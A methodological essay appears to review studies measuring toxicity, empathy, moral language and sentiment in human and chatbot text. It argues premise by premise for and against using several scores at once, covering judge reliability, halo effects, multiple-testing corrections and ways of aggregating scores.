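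The study that used most of the measures covered here, Xi and Singh's *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, looked at human writing. It scored Reddit posts for moral foundations, connotation frames, power, agency, subjectivity, sentiment, emotions and several other features. In these posts, people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Commenters sometimes quote a sentence from the post before giving their verdict, and Xi and Singh studied what makes commenters quote a sentence. They collected 24,672 posts with at least one quoted sentence. About a fifth of the sentences in these posts were quoted.

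Sentences with negative sentiment were more likely to be quoted, with odds ratios of 1.08 to 1.39 in the three most common types of event. An odds ratio above 1 means that the odds of being quoted rise with the feature. For sentences about actions and desires, the odds ratio was 1.34 for describing someone as having agency and 3.44 to 4.31 for moral language.

It would be a mistake to conclude that moral language mattered most. Xi and Singh marked agency as present or absent, but divided the moral scores by the number of words in the sentence. If those scores went into the analysis unchanged, an odds ratio of 4.31 compares a sentence made up entirely of moral words with one that has none. Adding one moral word to a 20-word sentence would multiply the odds by only about:

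4.31^(1/20) ≈ 1.08

So agency may have made more difference in a typical sentence, despite its smaller odds ratio.

Xi and Singh's subjectivity score is really another sentiment score. They gave weakly subjective words 0.5 and strongly subjective words 1, then made the scores of negative words negative and those of neutral words zero. A furious sentence could therefore score close to −1, while a purely factual one scored 0. This would explain the odd finding that "subjective" sentences and sentences full of factual details were both quoted less. A high subjectivity score means positive wording, and the study had already found that negative wording attracts attention.

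Other parts of the study do show differences in blame that sentiment would miss. Being mean to someone and being bullied are both unpleasant, and sentences about either tended to attract attention. But commenters were more likely to blame a person who was mean and less likely to blame one who was bullied.

Xi and Singh tested each feature separately. Angry sentences often combine negative, moral and forceful words, so each feature could predict quoting even if they all reflected the same anger. The study therefore can't show whether moral foundations or connotation frames improve the prediction once sentiment is known. It also doesn't show how well the measures work on text from language models.

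### Toxicity and moral language in election posts

In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also studied posts that came mostly from human accounts. They collected 726,566 posts on X from the five weeks around the 2024 US election. They counted a post as toxic if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it as harmful, which it did for 15.2% of them, and used MoralBERT and an emotion classifier to score only the flagged posts.

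Right-leaning posts about immigration were flagged as toxic twice as often as left-leaning ones (36.8% against 18.5%). But the flagged posts on both sides had similar moral profiles, with care the leading value in 34.2% of those on the right and 32.7% of those on the left. The moral labels suggest that the two sides often invoked the same value, a similarity that the toxicity rates alone would hide.

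That similarity may partly come from the topic, since two posts can both mention care while disagreeing about who deserves it. Violent crime had the highest flag rate of any issue, at 57.8%, and harm was the most common moral label for its flagged posts. A post that only describes an assault could get both the toxicity flag and the harm label without being hostile or making a moral argument. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their toxicity tool can't reliably separate descriptions of violence from attacks on people.

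Scoring only toxic posts also prevents comparison with non-toxic ones. If 34% of toxic posts about immigration appeal mainly to care, the figure for non-toxic posts might be 10% or 60%, so readers can't tell whether appeals to care are more common in toxic posts. A study of how toxicity relates to moral language in chatbot replies should also score a random sample of non-toxic replies.

### Using empathetic text to make a model less toxic

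In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) measured empathy and toxicity, and also used empathy to change toxicity. They asked whether the "expert" model in DExperts, the method for making GPT-2 less toxic, would work better if its training comments were empathetic as well as harmless.

An EPITOME classifier scored 2.3 million lines of harmless comments, and expert models were trained on small selections of them. GPT-2 then wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, which were sentence fragments rather than dialogue. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

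| Text used to train the expert | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| All 2.3 million lines | 13.3% |
| 7,500 random lines | 16.8% |
| 7,500 lines chosen for empathy overall | 15.6% |
| 7,500 lines chosen for emotional reactions | 17.3% |
| 7,500 lines chosen for interpretations | 14.9% |
| 7,500 lines chosen for explorations | 9.9% |

Choosing lines by overall empathy made little difference. Choosing them for explorations (interest in the other person's experience) worked better than using the full collection, while choosing them for warmth and concern worked no better than choosing at random. A single empathy score would not have shown this difference. Two people who compared 100 pairs of continuations also judged the explorations version less toxic than the random one, although their agreement was low (kappa of 0.30).

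It is less clear that empathy was responsible. The classifier was applied to unfamiliar text, without the messages the comments answered, and labelled about a fifth of the lines as strong interpretations. It seems unlikely that so many ordinary online comments showed a specific understanding of someone's feelings. The "explorations" may often have been plain questions, and a model that has learned to ask questions may have fewer chances to insult anyone. In one published example, GPT-2 turned a prompt about a neighbour into a question. Lahnala and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training another expert on questions that showed no interest in anyone's feelings.

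## The argument for several measures, premise by premise

The argument that several measures give a fuller picture than sentiment alone has four premises:

1. Toxicity, expressed empathy, moral appeal, connotation and subjectivity are different from sentiment and from one another.
2. The tools measure them well enough on generated dialogue.
3. The scores differ because the texts differ, not because the tools make different errors.
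4. The extra scores change conclusions that matter.

If all four premises are true of a set of measures, researchers learn more from that set than from sentiment alone. But a premise can be true of only some measures, so researchers have to justify each score they add.

### Premise 1: the properties are different

The sample replies to the person who reported their sister's boss are the simplest evidence for the first premise.

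| Reply | Sentiment | Toxic? | Expressed empathy | Moral appeal | What the wording implies about people | Subjective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely..." | Mostly negative | No | Strong | None, though it mentions hurt | The user is suffering | Yes |
| B: "You betrayed your sister..." | Negative | Probably | None | Loyalty | The user is to blame and the sister is a victim | Yes |
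| C: "Many companies have a hotline..." | Neutral | No | None | None | Nothing about the user | No |
| D: "People from your background..." | Positive | Probably | Weak at most | None stated | The user did well, but their group is bad with rules | Yes |
| E: "Damn right you reported him..." | Positive | No | Weak | None stated | The user took action and deserves praise | Yes |

Toxicity separates A from B and D from E, which sentiment can't do. Subjectivity does the least here, because comfort, condemnation, insult and praise all get the same label. (Only in Reply B does the verb carry most of the implication about people, so a list of verb frames would miss much of that column.)

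However, these examples were invented to separate the properties. In real output, the properties might nearly always rise and fall together, and one score would then be enough.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten Chinese language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and "They are". They labelled the sentiment of each sentence by a vote of three classifiers and scored its toxicity with Perspective. In nearly all the models, sentences about "them" were more negative and more toxic than sentences about "us". Measuring sentiment alone would have led to the same main conclusion.

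The two measures did differ on the effect of instruction training. Models trained to follow instructions generally had a smaller sentiment gap between "us" and "them" than models without that training, but the toxicity gap often persisted. Measuring only sentiment would have made the training look more effective than it was. Yet the toxicity gaps were typically only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, small enough that Perspective might just give slightly higher scores to sentences containing "they". Swapping the pronouns in the finished sentences, as Yue and Vance did with news comments, would help rule this out.

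Older research on comments that people wrote also suggests that toxicity and sentiment are distinct. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) reports correlations between −0.20 and −0.38, so toxic comments tended to be negative, but only loosely. Part of the looseness comes from poor measurement, because random errors weaken any correlation. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without them:

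corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the sentiment scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the toxicity labels 0.7, correcting for unreliability would change the correlation from −0.38 to −0.38 / √0.35, or about −0.64. Both tools must therefore be reliable for a low correlation between their scores to be good evidence that the properties differ, since a tool that produced random numbers would be uncorrelated with everything.

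Scores from the same family can overlap heavily. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) used Perspective to score tweets for toxicity and four related properties. The median correlation between the five scores was 0.85, so the researchers averaged them into one. Listing all five in a table would exaggerate how many distinct properties had been measured, as would listing the overlapping empathy questions that Kumar and colleagues identified.

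### Premise 2: the tools measure them well enough

The best support for the second premise comes from sentiment and toxicity. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, LLM judges' ratings of machine-written sentences were close to the human average for both. Several tools can also distinguish warm machine-written replies from neutral ones. There is much less evidence for the other properties, and most of it comes from human-written text.

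A judge that gives consistent ratings may still miss changes in the property it is supposed to rate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges with small edits to a text. Some edits changed the property in question and others changed only the style, with human annotators deciding the direction of each change. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should and 0.319 for changing it when they should. Part of this gap comes from the cut-offs, which the researchers set so that every judge would be stable. The judges tended to detect when a claim covered more cases but miss when it became more certain. In a chatbot's advice, that could mean missing the difference between "This may upset your sister" and "This will upset your sister".

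Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that LLM judges are better suited to clear, surface-level signs of harm than to anything that depends on nuance or context. This is a problem because sentiment already captures many of the surface signs, and researchers add other measures largely to capture the nuance. Chehbouni and colleagues say that a judge's output often looks plausible even when it is wrong, so reading a few of its explanations is a weak check.

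Defenders of the premise can reply that "well enough" depends on the claim. A tool that misses half of all moral appeals could still show that one chatbot moralises five times as often as another, provided it misses about the same share from both. To test a measure for their own study, researchers can take 50 replies and write two edited versions of each, one that changes the property being measured and one that changes only the wording. If the score changes as much in the second version as in the first, they should drop the measure.

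### Premise 3: the differences come from the texts

When a study reports that two chatbots differ in empathy but not in toxicity, the measurement tools might have produced this pattern, though readers will attribute it to the chatbots. The tools are a more likely cause if they make more errors on one chatbot's replies than on the other's.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, measured how much the choice of language model affects a score. They gave seven models from different companies the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every transcript on the same 13 measures, with identical definitions and scales. On average, the variation in scores had three sources:

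- 34% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on.
- 33% came from some models giving higher scores than others across the board.
- 32% came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts.

Using the same model for every text removes the second source of variation from comparisons. That leaves 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or about 52%, so nearly half of the remaining variation would still depend on the researcher's choice of model.

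The models scored sentiment much more consistently than the average measure. Differences between transcripts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores but only 13% for integrity, one of several measures of company culture. The average correlation between models was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. The models agreed best on the most familiar measure, which is awkward for anyone who wants to measure more than sentiment.

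More detailed instructions may not solve the problem. For one measure, the prompt specified which kinds of words to count and how to turn the count into a ratio, and agreement fell to 0.23. Language models may just be bad at counting words in transcripts that average 3,900 words. The models were also fairly cheap ones from late 2025. Newer models disagreed less, but they still disagreed substantially.

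Averaging the seven models helped more with ranking transcripts than with scoring them. The average ranked transcripts reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but its scores were reliable on only five. If the same holds for generated dialogue, claims about which chatbot appeals to fairness more often are safer than claims about how often each one does.

### Separating the property from the method

Psychologists have long had this problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. In the invented example below, trained classifiers and an LLM judge score the same replies for empathy and sentiment. The judge gives both scores in a single answer.

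| | Empathy, classifier | Sentiment, classifier | Empathy, judge | Sentiment, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, classifier | (0.90) | | | |
| Sentiment, classifier | 0.35 | (0.92) | | |
| Empathy, judge | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.88) | |
| Sentiment, judge | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which a researcher could estimate by retraining the classifiers and rerunning the judge. Campbell and Fiske would check the other figures as follows:

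- Two methods should agree about the same property. They do, at 0.55 for empathy and 0.65 for sentiment.
- That agreement should be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by different methods. It is, since those are 0.35 and 0.30.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different properties measured by the same method. The classifiers pass, at 0.35, but the judge fails, at 0.75.

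With three or more properties, the pattern of correlations between them should also look similar whichever methods the researcher uses.

The judge's empathy score correlates more strongly with its own sentiment score (0.75) than with the classifier's empathy score. Empathy and sentiment correlate at only 0.30 to 0.35 everywhere else in the table, so much of the 0.75 probably comes from the judge. A researcher who used only the judge might wrongly conclude that empathetic replies are nearly always positive.

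Real data can look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint figures from a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably rating how much they liked each child, which is known as the halo effect.

The matrix works only if the methods are reasonably independent. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation tool. The 0.85 may partly reflect the Jigsaw data behind both Perspective and Detoxify, so it isn't necessarily better evidence than the 0.72. Hartmann and colleagues similarly argue that when the labels in a test of Perspective follow the same scheme as its training data, a good result shows that Perspective learned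 the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

Two language models aren't fully independent methods either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In 31 of 35 cases, the judge's average score was lower than people's. Noise in the human labels could explain part of this pattern, but a shared tendency to score harshly would also make the judges look more trustworthy than they are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix of this kind to study models' personalities, but for this reason kept human ratings as its main standard for behaviour.

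### When one prompt produces all the scores

Asking a judge for six scores in one prompt takes less compute than asking for each separately, but the scores may all reflect one overall impression. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language models compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, all in one response. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Some of this overlap is real, because good answers are often both more correct and more complete, but style and correctness are unlikely to be almost the same thing.

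In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether language models confuse criteria. They made 18 kinds of edits, each aimed at a particular aspect of a text's quality, and found that the models often did. A dialogue researcher could run a similar test by adding a friendly swear word to a reply and checking whether its empathy score falls.

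Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt helps, but how much is unclear. Sunkavalli (2026) found in *LLM Judges as Raters* that scoring each aspect of a student essay in its own call halved the halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues scored their criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models didn't. Sunkavalli also found no convincing evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters, so replacing the judge with a person who fills in six scales at once wouldn't necessarily help.

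The third premise is therefore plausible when each score comes from a separate call or tool and human labels show similar error rates for the groups in the study. If one prompt produced every score, readers should assume some overlap until the researchers show otherwise.

### Premise 4: the extra scores change conclusions that matter

Some extra scores have clearly changed conclusions, as when Dammu and colleagues found caste discrimination in conversations with low toxicity scores. But adding random numbers would change conclusions too, so researchers also need to show that a new score improves conclusions.

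One way is to test whether it helps predict a human judgment. Suppose 200 users rate how respected they felt in a conversation. The researcher first predicts these ratings from sentiment alone, then adds five other scores and checks whether the predictions improve. The usual measure, R², is the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores can account for. It never falls when a researcher adds a score to the same data, even a meaningless one, so the researcher should use an adjusted version:

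adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here *n* is the number of conversations and *p* is the number of scores. Suppose R² is 0.10 with sentiment and 0.12 with all six scores:

- Sentiment alone: 1 − 0.90 × 199 / 198 ≈ 0.095
- All six scores: 1 − 0.88 × 199 / 193 ≈ 0.093

The five extra scores have added nothing useful. If R² had risen to 0.16, adjusted R² would be about 0.13, which would be an improvement. It also helps to include reply length from the start, so that a new score doesn't appear useful just because it measures length.

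Giorgi and colleagues tested their psychological measures by comparing the size of the prediction errors with and without them, correcting for the number of comparisons. A stricter test would use conversations that were left out when fitting the predictions, because chance patterns usually do not reappear in new data.

This test is limited because a measure of harm can matter even if it doesn't predict what users like. For example, someone who shares a chatbot's prejudice may enjoy the conversation. A measure of covert discrimination would be better tested against the judgments of people who know how such discrimination works, or of people from the affected group.

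### More scores, more false findings

Suppose a researcher compares two chatbots on five properties in four kinds of conversation, which makes 20 tests. By the usual standard, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If the chatbots are actually identical and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, one of the 20 tests will give a false result. Overlap between the scores lowers the 64% probability of at least one false result but not the average, because the false findings then tend to occur together. A researcher who finds three significant differences in related scores may think they confirm one another when all three come from the same chance variation.

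The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test must then meet a 0.25% threshold, and the chance of any false finding drops to about 5%. To keep the same chance of detecting a real difference, the researcher needs about 1.9 times as many conversations. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids most of this increase. Corrections for multiple tests don't protect against a biased tool. Claude Haiku's false trend in news comments was a systematic error, so more comments would only have made it look more certain.

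Researchers can also choose which results to report. With six properties, three judges and four versions of the prompt, one comparison has 72 possible results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and at least one reversed the difference in 68.3% of the cases where a real one existed.

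Some of those models were so small that a careful researcher wouldn't have used them. But even the best models in the study could lead an honest researcher astray. They produced wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before they start and report every combination they try. Researchers who use several measures should also register those in advance and report them all, including the ones that showed no effect.

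### Adding the scores together

A single total seems to solve the problem of too many scores. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the ranking may depend on them. Here are two invented chatbots:

| | Empathy | Freedom from toxicity | Total with 40% weight on empathy | Total with 60% weight on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chatbot B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

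Chatbot B wins with the first set of weights and Chatbot A with the second. The result depends on a judgment about whether warmth makes up for hostility, but readers can't see that from a score given to two decimal places. Warmth probably doesn't make up for hostility in a companion app that vulnerable people use.

Totals can also look more precise than the ratings behind them. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that use software tools, has a judge rate five aspects of each dialogue in separate calls, choosing from five levels between 0 and 1. A fixed formula gives 30% of the weight to correctness, 10% to adaptability and 20% to each of the other three aspects. The paper warns against interpreting small differences in the second decimal place. In a test of 100 dialogues, moving four of them up one level on an aspect raises the average for that aspect by 0.01.

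Rankings can hide even more. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the five criterion scores explained about 74% of the variation in one judge's overall verdicts but only about 10% in another's, so the second judge was mostly deciding on some other basis. When the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess, the criteria appeared to explain nearly all the variation. The conversion had removed the evidence that the second judge wasn't following its instructions. Publishing the separate scores next to any total would let readers see such problems and try other weights.

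### From turns to a whole dialogue

Most tools score one turn at a time, so researchers also have to combine the scores. Suppose a chatbot speaks 12 times in each of two dialogues. In the first, 11 turns have a toxicity score of 0.02 and one abusive turn scores 0.86. In the second, every turn scores 0.10.

| | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abusive turn | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
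| No abusive turn | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The dialogue with the abusive turn has a slightly *lower* mean toxicity, but its maximum clearly shows the abuse. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots, similarly gives a dialogue the lowest quality score of any of its turns by default.

However, the maximum score depends on the dialogue's length. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, it will flag at least one turn in about 10% of harmless dialogues with 10 turns, and in about 39% of those with 50. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that the highest toxicity score also rises as researchers draw more samples from a model. A chatbot could therefore look more toxic just because it keeps people talking longer. Researchers can compare the same number of turns from each dialogue, and should read the highest-scoring turns, because a single false alarm can determine the result.

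*TurnNat* (2026), which measures how natural the turn-taking sounds in spoken conversation, compromises by averaging the mean of all the parts with the mean of the worst quarter. In the example above, this would give the first dialogue about 0.20 and the second 0.10, which puts them in the right order without making the score depend entirely on one turn.

The timing of a turn can matter too. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites evidence that early turns have an outsized effect on how people judge a conversation. It reports one score that counts all turns equally and another that uses turn-specific weights, so readers can check whether the weighting affects the result.

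The best way to aggregate scores depends on the property. One vicious remark can ruin a conversation, so toxicity should be measured by the maximum score or the share of dialogues with at least one confirmed toxic turn. Averaging makes more sense for empathy, but only over replies to messages in which the user describes a problem.

### Would one good measure be better?

Some researchers would avoid most of these difficulties by choosing one measure that fits the research question. The review by Hartmann and colleagues supports this approach, because many of the studies it covered were about hate speech, political incivility or safety but measured toxicity. One tool built to measure the right property might have fixed those studies, while adding five more scores would not have.

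A single measure is also easier to check. Suppose a researcher has 1,200 human labels and each property of interest occurs in about 10% of replies. If all the labels go to one property, the margin of error for its rate is about 1.7 percentage points. If the researcher splits them evenly among six properties, each gets 200 labels and the margin grows to about 4.2 points.

However, researchers don't always know what they are looking for. Someone who measured only toxicity in the hiring conversations, even carefully, would have missed the discrimination. Breaking a property into parts can also improve the measurement. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had language models judge search results on four criteria and combined the answers. Using all four was the most reliable approach, and a smaller set did better in only two of 12 experiments. But the criteria were all parts of one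 property, relevance, so the result supports defining a property in detail much more than it supports collecting scores for unrelated properties.

The case for one main measure is stronger when a study has a definite question. If the question is whether a support bot treats some customers with contempt, the researcher should define contempt, collect most of the labels for it, and include sentiment as a simple baseline to see whether the new measure adds anything. A broad set of scores is more useful for exploring. The researcher can run all of them on half of the conversations, read the replies that stand out, and then use the other half to test any patterns found.
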